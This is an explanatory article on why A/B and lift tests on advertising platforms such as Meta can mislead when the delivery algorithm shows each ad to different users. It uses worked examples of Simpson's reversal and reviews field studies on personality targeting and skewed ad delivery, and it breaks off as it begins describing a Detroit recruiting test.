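# Can experiments be trusted when an algorithm chooses who sees what?

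## How an advertising platform picks viewers and runs a test

Online advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google sell companies the chance to show ads to their users and offer tools for running experiments on those ads. In the most familiar kind of experiment, the A/B test, the platform randomly divides users into groups, reserves one version of an ad for each group, and reports which version did better. Each version, together with its group of users, is an arm of the test.

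Random assignment determines less in an A/B test than in a drug trial, because it determines only which ad a user may see. Whether the user sees it depends on the delivery algorithm, the platform's software for placing ads. The algorithm favors people likely to respond and makes a separate prediction for each ad, so the people who saw ad A may differ from the people who saw ad B. A difference in sales between the two groups may come from the ads, the people, or both, and the advertiser cannot tell how much each contributed.

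Researchers call this pattern divergent delivery, and those who run field studies on the platforms still have to account for it in their designs. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of comments under social media posts, describes a campaign designed to limit it. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues expected selection by algorithm to spread to other fields as those fields adopted the same machine-learning methods.

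### One impression, step by step

An impression is one showing of one ad to one user. We can follow one through an invented example from *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024), in which a landscaper near Houston creates gardens that use native plants and little water. The landscaper wants leads, which are inquiries good enough for a sales team to follow up, and has two ads. The "aesthetics" ad shows decorative rocks and water features. The "sustainability" ad presents the same kind of garden as a way to save water.

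The landscaper begins by filling in a campaign form. The landscaper chooses an objective, such as making people aware of the brand or getting them to act, and an audience, here high-income homeowners over 30 within 50 miles of the city. The form also includes a budget, a bid and the ad itself. *Bidding*, a page of technical documentation from Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, also lists a choice of how quickly to spend the money. According to the advertising practitioner Jon Loomer (2025), Meta now normally sets the bid automatically, within limits that an advertiser can impose.

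Then a user in the audience opens the app. For each ad space, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) lists three ingredients in an ad's score on Facebook: the advertiser's bid, the predicted probability that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality, judged partly from how often people hide it. Google ranks ads similarly, by bids, campaign goals and quality, according to its page *About the Display Network ad auction*.

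Advertisers do not know the exact formula, but a simplified version with made-up numbers shows how it works. Suppose the landscaper bids $40 for a lead, all ads have the same quality, and the score is the bid times the predicted probability of a lead. For a user who often comments on nature photos, the platform predicts a 0.5% chance of a lead from the sustainability ad, which scores 20 cents, and a 0.2% chance from the aesthetics ad, which scores 8 cents. The strongest rival, an ad for running shoes, scores 12 cents. This user sees the landscaper's ad if the sustainability version is in the auction, but the running shoe ad if the aesthetics version is. If the two predictions are swapped for a user who posts about crafts and home decor, the aesthetics ad wins and the sustainability ad loses, so the difference in predictions is enough to cause divergent delivery.

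The winner pays only the minimum that would have won the auction. If the user later fills in the landscaper's form, a small piece of code on the confirmation page (a "conversion pixel") reports a conversion, the action an advertiser wants. During the campaign, the delivery system learns which types of user tend to convert and adjusts the landscaper's effective bid for each type accordingly, so the mix of viewers in the third week may differ from the mix on the first day.

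Viewers also differ from non-viewers for reasons other than the platform's predictions. A homeowner who is on vacation and never opens Facebook sees no ads, and probably does little online shopping that week either. If another advertiser bids heavily for mothers, fewer mothers see the landscaper's ad. These differences make comparing people who saw an ad with people who did not a poor way to measure the ad's effect, even after statistical correction. In their 2022 study, Gordon and colleagues had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each Facebook user and 663 randomized experiments to check against. For early steps toward a purchase, such as viewing a product page, the experiments showed a median increase of 29% among people who saw the ads. The better of two correction methods estimated 83%.

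### How the platform assigns users to arms

Randomization is the remedy, and the platforms use it. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Four of its five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. When an advertiser creates a test, the system draws a random 64-bit number called a salt. It joins the salt to each user's identifier and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The system divides that number by a large prime and uses the remainder to place the user in one of many buckets. It then assigns the buckets to the test's arms in the proportions the advertiser chose.

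Within a test, the hash gives the same result for a user every time, so someone who logs in tomorrow from another device stays in the same arm. A user's arm in one test doesn't help predict their arm in another because each test has its own salt. The calculation also doesn't depend on people's interests or habits, so in a large test each arm starts with nearly the same share of nature lovers, craft hobbyists and everyone else.

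Assignment to an arm makes a user eligible to see that arm's ad and no other ad in the test. Exposure, meaning that the user actually sees the ad, still depends on the auction. If the sustainability ad wins an auction for someone in the aesthetics arm, the platform withholds it and shows the next best ad instead. If the aesthetics ad loses, that person sees another ad, such as one for running shoes, but stays in the aesthetics arm even if they never see the landscaper's ad.

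### What an A/B test counts

Meta's *Ad Study*, a reference page for developers, gives the question "Is Creative A doing better than Creative B?" as an example of what an A/B test is for. (A "creative" is the content of an ad.) To answer it, the platform counts only the conversions in each arm that it links to an exposure to an ad.

Burtch and colleagues give an example in which ad A costs $250, gets 60,000 impressions and is credited with 20 conversions, while ad B costs $180, gets 40,000 impressions and is credited with 30. Ad A therefore costs $12.50 per conversion and ad B costs $6. To check whether luck could explain the difference, the system runs many simulations, each with conversion rates that fit the data, and counts how often each ad has the lower cost per conversion. It reports the winner's share of the simulations to the advertiser as a degree of confidence.

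That confidence accounts only for the error that comes from having few conversions. It would be just as high if the platform had shown ad B to people who were already more likely to convert, because the simulations take each ad's viewers as given. The advertiser also can't tell from the $6 figure how many of the 30 people would have converted without any ad.

Meta's *Split Testing* doesn't address the first of these gaps. It tells advertisers to change one variable at a time, so that they can identify the specific difference that improves performance. If an advertiser changes only the picture, the chain of events does start with the picture. But a different picture also changes the predictions, the auctions and the viewers, and the reported difference includes all of those effects. The page does address the second gap, saying that an advertiser who doubts the crediting rule should ask Meta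 for a lift study, which "can show the true causal impact" of the ads.

### How a lift test withholds the ad

A lift test compares running a campaign with not running it. The platform randomly puts most of the audience in a test group, which is eligible to see the campaign, and the rest in a control group, which is not. In the median experiment of the 2022 Facebook study, the split was 90 to 10.

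The hard part is deciding what control users should see instead of the ad. Some early tests showed them an unrelated public service announcement. As Braun and Schwartz point out, the delivery algorithm treats the announcement as another ad and picks a separate audience for it, so this comparison also suffers from divergent delivery. Facebook instead lets the landscaper's ad compete in auctions for control users exactly as it does for test users. When the ad wins, the system removes it at the last moment and shows the runner-up, which is the ad the user would have seen without the landscaper's campaign. This assumes that rival advertisers do not change their bids in response to the campaign, which Gordon and colleagues think is reasonable over a few weeks. The algorithm applies what it learns during the campaign to both groups alike.

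The platform then counts all conversions in both groups, whether or not it can link them to an ad. This can give a very different result from counting only the conversions credited to ads. Meta's *Lift Study* includes a sample report (its figures may be made up) in which 1.86 million of 2.33 million test users saw the campaign. Those viewers made about 87,000 conversions, and a generous crediting rule could credit all of them to the ads. But the whole test group made about 104,400 conversions, and the control group, scaled up to the same size, made about 104,600. The estimate of incremental conversions, those that would not have happened without the campaign, is minus 163, with a margin of more than 3,000 either way, so the campaign may have had no effect.

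This comparison can also be used to estimate the effect per viewer. Suppose the landscaper's test group has 100,000 people, 40,000 of whom see the ad. The test group produces 300 leads, and a control group of the same size produces 260. The difference is 40 leads, or 0.04% of the test group. Statisticians call this the intent-to-treat effect, because it averages over everyone the landscaper meant to reach. The ad is very unlikely to have influenced the 60,000 people who never saw it, so all 40 extra leads can be attributed to the 40,000 who did. Dividing 0.04% by 0.4, the share of the test group who saw the ad, gives 0.1%, or one extra lead per thousand viewers.

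### Potential outcomes and the mix of viewers

Potential outcomes, the standard way to define a causal effect, make it easier to state precisely what these tools estimate. Before the test, each homeowner has several possible outcomes, and the test makes one of them real. Earlier work on ad experiments mostly used two, one with the ad and one without. Braun and Schwartz use four, to separate being eligible for an ad from seeing it. If A is the aesthetics ad and B is the sustainability ad, each homeowner's potential outcomes are Y(A, seen), Y(A, unseen), Y(B, seen) and Y(B, unseen), where Y is 1 if the homeowner becomes a lead and 0 if not.

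The lift of the aesthetics ad is its causal effect on this homeowner, Y(A, seen) − Y(A, unseen). The lift of the sustainability ad is Y(B, seen) − Y(B, unseen). A homeowner who sees neither ad will behave the same way in either arm, so Y(A, unseen) equals Y(B, unseen). These terms cancel when the second lift is subtracted from the first, leaving Y(A, seen) − Y(B, seen). This is the content effect for that homeowner, the difference the choice of ad makes.

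Nobody can observe both of those outcomes for one person, so an experiment compares averages over groups instead. This works if the groups contain the same mix of people. If they do not, the difference in averages also includes the difference between the groups, and the estimate is confounded. Suppose the sustainability ad brings in more leads per viewer. Homeowners may like the idea of saving water, or the nature lovers who saw the ad may have responded better to any ad from this landscaper. The landscaper cannot separate these explanations using the data, because Meta and Google do not report results by the fine-grained types their predictions depend on.

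A test is *balanced* if both ads reached the same mix of people, and *representative* if that mix matches the audience the advertiser defined. Suppose nature lovers make up 20% of the landscaper's audience. If they are 60% of the viewers of each ad, the test is balanced but unrepresentative. The landscaper learns which ad works better on that 60-40 mix, but can't assume the answer holds for Houston homeowners in general. If they are 60% of the viewers of one ad and 30% of the viewers of the other, the test is also unbalanced, and the comparison does not isolate the content effect for any group of people. The ad that works worse on every type of user can even get the better overall result.

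### What chance decides in each tool

Braun and Schwartz write that an experimenter "should not expect users to be randomly assigned to ad treatments". Burtch and colleagues object that users are randomly assigned to the ad they are eligible to see. Both are right, because the platform randomizes eligibility and the delivery algorithm then chooses which eligible users see the ad. They also agree that the test therefore measures the combined effect of each ad and the algorithm's choice of viewers. Burtch and colleagues consider this a purpose of the tool, since an advertiser who will keep using the algorithm wants to know how each ad performs with it.

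In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns each user to one of the ads, but its algorithm chooses which of those users see the ad. The reported result is based on the users who saw each ad, so it compares two groups that the algorithm picked.

In a lift test, the platform randomly divides people into test and control groups, and the auction again determines who in the test group sees the ad. The result is still valid because the platform compares the full groups, including people who didn't see the ad. It excludes people for whom the ad never entered an auction, but does so in both groups. The effect per viewer is a sound causal estimate for the kind of people the algorithm chose to show the ad to, under the market conditions during the test.

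Meta also lets an advertiser run lift tests on two ads at once, each with its own control group. The landscaper would get a valid lift for the aesthetics ad among the people the algorithm picked for it, many of them craft hobbyists, and a valid lift for the sustainability ad among the people it picked for that ad, many of them nature lovers. Subtracting one lift from the other would still compare the ads' effects on different groups of people.

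## How unequal delivery can reverse a test result

When two ads reach different people, subtracting one ad's lift from the other's can exaggerate the difference between them or even make the worse ad look better. The reversal can happen even in a very large test in which the platform has randomized eligibility correctly. Braun and Schwartz explain how with a small model that has two ads and two kinds of user and requires only weighted averages.

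### Hidden types and the mix each ad reaches

The model sorts users into types, each of which stands for everything the platform knows about a person that affects which ads they see. One type might be men who get political memes from friends, post to Instagram at least weekly and will probably buy gardening supplies next month. The advertiser never sees these types. A real platform may distinguish a huge number of them, but the argument needs only two, which Braun and Schwartz call Poets and Quants. They call ad A "Words" and ad B "Numbers".

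The platform randomizes eligibility first, so both arms start with the same share of Poets. The algorithm then targets, or selects, some of the eligible users to see the ad. Outsiders can't reconstruct these decisions, so the model treats them as random, with a separate probability for each combination of user type and ad.

Suppose the audience is 60% Poets and 40% Quants, and 10,000 users are eligible for each ad. Each arm then has 6,000 Poets and 4,000 Quants. The algorithm shows Words to 1,160 Poets (19.3%) and 840 Quants (21%). It shows Numbers to 520 Poets (8.7%) and 1,480 Quants (37%). Both ads reach 2,000 people, but Quants make up 42% of those who see Words and 74% of those who see Numbers.

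Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information, gives the same shares directly:

share of a type among an ad's viewers = share of the type in the audience × (chance of targeting that type with the ad ÷ chance of targeting any eligible user with the ad)

For Quants and Numbers, this is 0.40 × (0.37 ÷ 0.20) = 0.74. A type is more common among viewers than in the population when the algorithm targets it more often than it targets the average user. Showing an ad more widely does not by itself change the mix. If the algorithm doubled both of its probabilities for Numbers, the ad would reach twice as many people, with the same share of Quants.

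Braun and Schwartz measure divergent delivery with an odds ratio. The viewers of Words include 58 Poets for every 42 Quants, or odds of 1.38. The viewers of Numbers include 26 Poets for every 74 Quants, or odds of 0.35. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that the test was balanced, with both ads reaching the same mix. A ratio above 1 means that Poets are more common among the viewers of Words than among the viewers of Numbers, and a ratio below 1 means that they are less common.

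An algorithm that targets Quants twice as often as Poets with each ad still has a ratio of 1. Under this pattern, called proportional targeting in the model, the test is balanced but unrepresentative.

### Three mixes, two winners

Suppose Words raises the probability of a conversion by 0.15 for a Poet and 0.27 for a Quant, while Numbers raises it by 0.05 for a Poet and 0.33 for a Quant. Poets respond better to Words and Quants to Numbers, but Quants respond more than Poets to both ads. Real lifts are far smaller, but dividing all four numbers by 100 would not change which ad wins in the comparisons below.

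A test measures an ad's average lift over the people who saw it. If the viewers had the same mix as the audience, the lift of Words would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 0.20. The lift of Numbers would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.33, or about 0.16. The table compares this case with two others that Braun and Schwartz work through.

| Delivery | Quants among viewers of Words | Quants among viewers of Numbers | Lift of Words | Lift of Numbers | Words minus Numbers, before rounding |
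|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the audience | 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.036 |
| More Quants, equally for both ads | 57% | 57% | 0.22 | 0.21 | +0.009 |
| A different mix for each ad | 42% | 74% | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.057 |

(The paper prints 0.25 instead of 0.26 in the last case, because the percentages it gives are rounded.)

The lifts for each type are the same in all three rows, and only the viewers change. An advertiser who runs a real test sees a result like the bottom row and concludes that Numbers is clearly better, even though Words is better in the audience as a whole.

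The reported difference, a lead of 0.057 for Numbers, is also wrong for the people who took part. Among people like those who saw Words, 42% of whom are Quants, Words is better by 0.033. Among people like those who saw Numbers, 74% of whom are Quants, Numbers is better by 0.018, about a third of the reported lead. Numbers would lead by 0.057 only in a group that was 98% Quants. In an appendix, Braun and Schwartz make the general point that under divergent delivery there are two content effects, one for each group of viewers, and that subtracting one measured lift from the other gives neither.

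### When the better ad loses

In that example, the advertiser has at least picked the ad that Quants prefer. A small change to the lifts removes even that consolation. Suppose Words has a lift of 0.12 for Poets and 0.31 for Quants, and Numbers has a lift of 0.08 for Poets and 0.29 for Quants. Words is now better for both types, so it is better for any mix of them. But if Quants are again 42% of the viewers of Words and 74% of the viewers of Numbers, the measured lifts are:

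- Words: 0.58 × 0.12 + 0.42 × 0.31 = 0.20
- Numbers: 0.26 × 0.08 + 0.74 × 0.29 = 0.24

Numbers wins the test although neither type responds better to it. Statisticians call this a Simpson's reversal, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A difference that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. Similarly, the better of two hospitals can have the higher death rate if it takes sicker patients.

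Someone comparing hospitals can look for a reversal by splitting the patients by how sick they were, but the advertiser can't split the viewers into Poets and Quants. The results would look nearly the same in this example as in the previous one, with Words at 0.20 and Numbers around 0.25, and they would look the same in a balanced test where Numbers really was better for everyone.

Braun and Schwartz (2021), in *The A/B Test Deception*, an earlier draft of their paper, give the exact condition for a reversal. Numbers wins if

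(lift of Numbers for Quants − lift of Numbers for Poets) × (share of Quants among viewers of Numbers − share of Quants among viewers of Words)

is greater than the average advantage of Words over Numbers among the people who saw Words. In the example, the product is 0.21 × 0.32 = 0.067. This is how much Numbers gains from having more responsive viewers. The average advantage of Words is 0.58 × 0.04 + 0.42 × 0.02 = 0.032. Numbers therefore wins by about 0.036, once rounding is taken out.

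So a reversal requires three conditions to hold together:

1. The better ad has only a small advantage within each type.
2. The types differ widely in how they respond to the worse ad.
3. The type that responds well to the worse ad is more common among that ad's viewers than among the better ad's viewers.

Such a small advantage is plausible, since the ads in a test often share a product, a brand and most of their wording. In this example, the result reverses if the share of Quants is more than about 15 percentage points higher among the viewers of Numbers, and the actual gap is 32 points.

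Braun and Schwartz think the test itself partly explains why an algorithm would deliver the ads this way. In an ordinary campaign, an algorithm that found that Words worked better for everyone could stop showing Numbers. In a test, it has to show Numbers to some people in the Numbers arm, and it will get the most conversions by choosing Quants. But Quants also respond best to Words, so if this were the only reason, the algorithm would show both ads to Quants and the test would stay balanced.

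For the result to reverse, the algorithm must also send Words to Poets more often than their responses justify. If it targeted each type in proportion to the ad's lift for that type, Quants would be 63% of the viewers of Words and 71% of the viewers of Numbers, and Words would still win, 0.24 to 0.23. Braun and Schwartz call the excess "overtargeting" and suggest that it could happen if the algorithm overestimates the differences between the ads. An auction could have the same effect even with accurate predictions, because a small difference in predicted response can decide whether a user sees an ad at all, as with the landscaper's two ads.

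A strict Simpson's reversal requires that no type respond better to the ad that wins the test, which is a demanding condition with thousands of types instead of two. But the wrong ad can win without a strict reversal, as in the first example, where Quants preferred Numbers.

### Where the error comes from

The table separates the effects of losing representativeness and losing balance. From the first row to the second, the viewers stop resembling the audience, but both ads still reach the same mix of people. Words' lead falls from 0.036 to 0.009, so the loss of representativeness accounts for an error of 0.027. From the second row to the third, the two ads no longer reach the same mix. Words goes from leading by 0.009 to trailing by 0.057, so the loss of balance accounts for a further 0.066.

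For the Simpson's reversal, the same calculation gives an error of 0.003 from representativeness and 0.064 from balance. Almost all of the error therefore comes from showing the ads to different people. An advertiser who checked only whether the viewers were typical of the audience would miss it.

The error can also be divided by ad. Braun and Schwartz show that, with two types, the error in an ad's lift is the product of two numbers: how far the share of Quants among its viewers is from their share in the audience, and how much more Quants respond to the ad than Poets do. In the first example, this gives:

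- Words: (0.42 − 0.40) × (0.27 − 0.15) = 0.002
- Numbers: (0.74 − 0.40) × (0.33 − 0.05) = 0.095

The measured lift of Words is almost exactly right for the audience. Nearly all the error comes from Numbers, which the algorithm showed to an unusual group that was also unusually responsive. Subtracting the error for Numbers from the error for Words gives −0.093, the same total as before.

In this example the algorithm's choices make Numbers look better than it is, but targeting can also make an ad look worse. Some people will buy whether or not they see the ad. Braun and Schwartz describe a case in which Poets are more likely to convert without an ad than Quants are with it. An algorithm that optimizes for conversions favors the Poets, although the ad changes the behavior of Quants more. The lift among the viewers is then lower than in the whole audience. So an advertiser who knows that the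 algorithm selected the viewers still can't tell whether the selection raised or lowered the result.

### When the error disappears

Each ad's error is a product of two numbers, so it is zero if either number is zero. Braun and Schwartz studied cases where neither is zero with a simulation, which let them know how every user would respond to either ad. They set up 800 "worlds", each with its own targeting and response probabilities, and generated 15 audiences of 200,000 users in each world. (These audiences are 60% Poets according to the paper's main text, but half Poets according to its appendix.) The algorithm targeted a fifth of the users. On average, 20% of users converted if they saw an ad, compared with 2% to 4% if they did not. Words produced 15% more conversions than Numbers overall.

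The worlds differed in four ways. Quants responded either as much as Poets or three times as much. The two types either responded to the ads in the same proportions, or Poets favored Words and Quants favored Numbers. The algorithm's overall preference ranged from five to one for Quants to five to one for Poets. The odds ratio for divergent delivery was 1/8, 1/4, 1, 4 or 8. For each world, Braun and Schwartz compared the test result with the true difference in the audience and with the result under proportional targeting.

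When Poets and Quants responded alike, the test was right on average under every targeting policy, even one that sent Words almost entirely to Poets and Numbers almost entirely to Quants.

Divergent delivery also caused no error when the types responded equally overall but preferred different ads. Sending each ad to the type that preferred it raised both measured lifts by the same amount, so the difference between them did not change. Showing both ads to a disproportionate number of Poets still caused an error, because this unrepresentative audience raised the measured lift of Words and lowered that of Numbers.

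Divergent delivery did distort the comparison when Quants responded three times as much as Poets. When the odds ratio was above 1, the Numbers ad reached more of the responsive Quants, which reduced the measured lead of Words and sometimes reversed it. This happened even when both types responded to the two ads in the same proportions, as in a Simpson's reversal. The distortion shrank when the algorithm targeted almost only Poets or almost only Quants, because the two ads' audiences could then hardly differ.

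The simulation cannot show how often real tests pick the wrong ad, because Braun and Schwartz chose the ranges themselves. They say they would have liked to measure the error on a real platform, but that would require running the same test with and without divergent delivery, which the platforms don't offer. The simulation does show that a large imbalance in delivery doesn't always produce a large error, because the error also depends on how differently the types respond. The advertiser can't observe that difference either.

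### Why a holdout in each arm is not enough

An obvious remedy is to give each ad its own holdout, as in Meta's lift tests on two ads at once.

We can use the Simpson's reversal example to check what holdouts fix. Suppose that, without any ad, 10% of Poets and 2% of Quants convert. The people targeted with Words are mostly Poets, so 6.6% of them would convert anyway. The people targeted with Numbers are mostly Quants, so only 4.1% of them would. Adding the ads' lifts of 20 points for Words and 23.5 points for Numbers gives conversion rates of 26.6% and 27.6%. A comparison without holdouts would therefore show Numbers slightly ahead.

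With holdouts, chance decides which of the people targeted with Words see it, so 58% of both those who see the ad and those held out are Poets. Subtracting the holdout's 6.6% conversion rate leaves a lift of 0.20. The same subtraction in the Numbers arm leaves a lift of 0.24. Each figure is a valid estimate of its ad's effect on the people the algorithm chose for it.

But the holdouts correct only for what the two groups would have done without an ad, not for how strongly each group responds to one. In this example, the correction makes the wrong answer look more convincing, because it widens Numbers' lead from 1 percentage point to 3.6. Before the correction, the Poets' higher conversion rate without an ad hid part of the error.

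In the earlier calculation for a single homeowner, the two unseen outcomes canceled and left the content effect because both belonged to the same person. Here, the unseen outcomes are averaged over two different groups, the people targeted with Words and the people targeted with Numbers, so the averages differ and do not cancel. To compare the ads fairly, the advertiser would need to know how Numbers affects the kind of people targeted with Words. The Numbers arm includes many such people because eligibility is random, but the algorithm does not show Numbers to the same mix of them, and the platform's results do not identify them.

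Holdouts remain the right tool for measuring one ad. Johnson and two coauthors developed a version called ghost ads, in which the platform records when people in the control group would have seen the ad. They tried it on an online retailer's campaign aimed at people who had already shown interest in the store, and found that the ads increased website visits by 17% and purchases by 11%. Using a public service announcement as the control would have severely biased the estimate. In *Leveraging Digital Advertising Platforms for Consumer Research*, Braun, De Langhe and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish studies of one ad with a holdout from studies that compare several ads, with or without holdouts.

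### Why reweighting by age and gender is not enough

An analyst could also correct the mix after the test by splitting the viewers into groups, comparing the ads within each group, and averaging the comparisons with the same weights for both ads. This would work if the platform reported results for Poets and Quants separately. In the Simpson's reversal example, Words is better by 0.04 for Poets and by 0.02 for Quants. The audience is 60% Poets and 40% Quants, so the weighted average is 0.032, which is the correct difference.

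The platforms report results by age and gender instead. In a test of job ads for the city of Detroit, Braun and Schwartz found that some ads had reached a larger share of women than others. They write that reweighting might have corrected the imbalance if gender had been the only characteristic the algorithm used. But suppose that half the viewers of each ad are women, and the women who saw each ad have the same mix of Poets and Quants as the men who saw it. The measured lifts are then 0.20 for Words and 0.24 for Numbers among both women and men. Numbers, the worse ad, wins in both groups, and reweighting by gender cannot change that, even though the test looks balanced by gender.

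Reweighting does help if gender is a good guide to type. If nearly all Quants were men, comparing the ads among men would come close to comparing them among Quants. But reweighting removes only the part of the imbalance that age and gender account for, and the advertiser cannot tell how much remains. Burtch and colleagues are more optimistic than Braun and Schwartz about designing a balanced test, but they agree on this point. They recommend checking age and gender, but warn that passing the check "does not guarantee balance on unobservables".

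More detailed data may not solve the problem. In the Facebook study by Gordon and colleagues, statistical correction fell short even though it used people's interests, their recent conversions and the platform's own predictions of how likely they were to act. The study compared people who saw an ad with people who did not, rather than the viewers of two ads. For outcomes such as purchases, the better of its two correction methods estimated a median lift of 24%, against 5% in the experiments.

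Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. To correct for the algorithm's selection, an analyst would have to estimate the chance that the ad entered each auction, that it won, and that the platform then showed it. That requires a record of the data the platform had on the user at the time of every auction. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each involving hundreds of pieces of data, and platforms do not usually keep such records.

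A platform could still reveal some of the hidden differences by reporting results for much finer groups of users. Braun and Schwartz suggest this for future research, but note that it would have serious implications for users' privacy.

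## What has been measured on real platforms

Braun and Schwartz used hypothetical mixes of viewers in their examples. Most researchers measuring real mixes have had to rely on the breakdowns by age, gender and location that Meta gives advertisers. One team has used Meta's internal data.

### Ads matched to personality

The debate over delivery grew out of *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether an ad works better when its message suits the viewer's personality. Facebook did not let advertisers target introverts, but let them target people by the pages they had liked. The researchers used a database of users' likes and their answers to a 100-question personality test to work out which likes went with which traits. For example, users who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and users who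 liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

They then ran ads for a British beauty retailer for a week, some written for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both versions to introverted and extraverted women. A second campaign did the same for a crossword app, using openness to experience (how much a person prefers novelty to the familiar) instead of extraversion. The table shows purchases for the retailer and installs for the app.

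| Audience | People who saw the matching ad | Purchases or installs per 10,000 | People who saw the other ad | Purchases or installs per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts (retailer) | 762,197 | 1.6 | 762,218 | 0.8 |
| Extraverts (retailer) | 814,308 | 1.4 | 791,270 | 1.1 |
| Low openness (app) | 18,210 | 96 | 8,926 | 41 |
| High openness (app) | 29,277 | 48 | 27,763 | 54 |

Women who saw a matching ad for the retailer were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw the mismatched ad, but they were no more likely to click. For the crossword app the ratio was 1.31, and the effect came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the mismatched ad, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A third campaign advertised a puzzle game to a single, mostly introverted audience. A message about winding down after a hard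 day led 0.37% of the people it reached to install the game, against 0.32% for the company's usual promise of intense action.

Matz and colleagues ran these as ordinary campaigns, without a test tool. In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a letter to the same journal that Facebook's algorithm might have influenced the results. For instance, the algorithm could have shown the introverted and extraverted ads to different groups of women within the introverted audience, and one group might have been more inclined to buy.

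A small difference between the groups could produce the roughly twofold gap in the top row of the table, because only about one in 8,000 of the women reached by the retailer's ads bought anything. If regular customers make nearly all the purchases, and they are 1% of the introverts who see one ad and 2% of those who see the other, the second ad will have about twice the purchase rate of the first, even if neither ad persuades anyone.

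In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues conceded that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but they thought this was unlikely to explain their results. They argued that the effects held up after adjusting for age and gender, according to *Leveraging Facebook for Behavioral Insights* (Zhang, 2024), a master's thesis on experiments in Facebook ads.

That argument is weak. Regular customers may be the same age as everyone else, and Gordon and colleagues could not correct for the algorithm's selection even with thousands of pieces of information about each user. The pattern of the retailer's results is a better defense. Selection alone could explain it only if the algorithm showed the introverted ad to the introverts who were readier to buy, and the extraverted ad to the extraverts who were readier to buy. That is possible, but the most likely reason would be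 that the ads did suit different people. The retailer's campaign is therefore fair evidence that matching ads to personality worked when the effect of Facebook's delivery is included. It is much weaker evidence of how far the messages themselves changed anyone's mind.

In the crossword campaign, among people low in openness, the matching ad reached twice as many people as the other ad. The reported costs per install imply that the campaign spent about $240 on the matching ad and $100 on the other, or roughly $20 and $8 a day. This is a further problem because the next study found that the budget alone can change who sees an ad.

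### Images that only a computer could see

For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and recorded who received them. How Facebook delivered ads mattered legally because the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had sued the company over discrimination in housing ads. The company had responded that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part.

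The researchers made their own version of random eligibility by generating 20 lists of a million random phone numbers each and uploading them to Facebook, which matched about 220,000 users to each list. Ads aimed at different lists therefore started with nearly the same mix of people and did not compete with each other. All the ads in an experiment ran at the same time, usually for about six hours.

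Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of 400,000 white voters around Wilmington and Raleigh and 400,000 Black voters around Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. If Facebook reported a viewer in Raleigh, that person was almost certainly one of the white voters. The researchers also built a second audience with the areas swapped, to check that geography was not causing the result. About a tenth of deliveries fell outside these areas, so the researchers could not infer those viewers' race.

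Ads with the same targeting and bidding strategy reached very different audiences. The audience could be more than 80% male for bodybuilding ads and more than 90% female for cosmetics ads. It could be over 85% Black for hip-hop ads and over 80% white for country music ads. Among job ads, in the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber work and 85% female for supermarket cashier positions.

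These figures alone do not show what the algorithm was responding to. It may have sent the bodybuilding ads to more men because men clicked on them more than women did in the first hour, or because it predicted from the start that men would be interested. Swapping parts of the ads provided a clue. An ad with a headline and text aimed at men but an image aimed at women went mainly to women, at the same rate as an ad with all three parts aimed at women.

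To separate the two explanations, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent. The image data remained in the file, but people saw only a blank white square, so they could not react differently to different images. Facebook still delivered the ads to significantly different mixes of men and women, depending on the hidden image. Its software must therefore have classified the images automatically and used the result to choose viewers. Viewers' reactions may add to the skew later in a campaign, but it can begin without them.

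Keeping a test short may not prevent divergent delivery. The algorithm makes predictions from the ad itself as well as learning from clicks, so the two arms can differ starting with the first impression. If it learned only from clicks, they would start out balanced and drift apart.

The size of the skew is harder to generalize to ordinary tests. Ali and colleagues chose ad topics with strong stereotypes, and in most of their campaigns they asked Facebook to find people who would click. Two versions of one company's ad usually have much more in common than ads for cosmetics and bodybuilding do. The researchers also measured only who received the ads, so their results don't show whether the skew would have changed which ad won a comparison.

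### When prices cause the skew

An algorithm can also skew delivery without predicting that one group is more interested. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran ads promoting science and engineering that were meant for men and women equally. More men than women saw them, even though Facebook had more female users and women clicked at higher rates than men. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that price explains the gap, because other advertisers bid heavily for women, especially young women, and an ad meant for everyone loses more of those auctions.

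If women cost more to reach than men, ads with small budgets should reach proportionally fewer of them. Ali and colleagues tested this by running an identical ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. At the lowest budgets, more than 55% of the people reached were men, and at high budgets fewer than 45% were. They ran the experiment once with their random phone lists and once with all US users, and the share of women was larger at higher budgets both times.

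High prices for reaching women don't necessarily unbalance an A/B test on their own, because they can reduce both ads' delivery to women equally. But they can magnify small differences in the algorithm's predictions. A woman sees whichever of the two ads she is eligible for when rival ads score low in the auction, but if the rivals score high, only the ad with the better prediction may reach her. Giving the arms different budgets can also unbalance a test, even if the ads are identical.

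### A recruiting test in Detroit

None of this evidence comes from inside a platform's own testing tool. Braun and Schwartz used such a tool and found that it did not keep the arms alike. In the summer of 2018, they helped the city of Detroit look for messages that would attract job applicants. The city planned to use the results in posters and flyers as well as online, so it needed to know how people responded to the messages themselves, apart from any effect of Facebook's algorithm.

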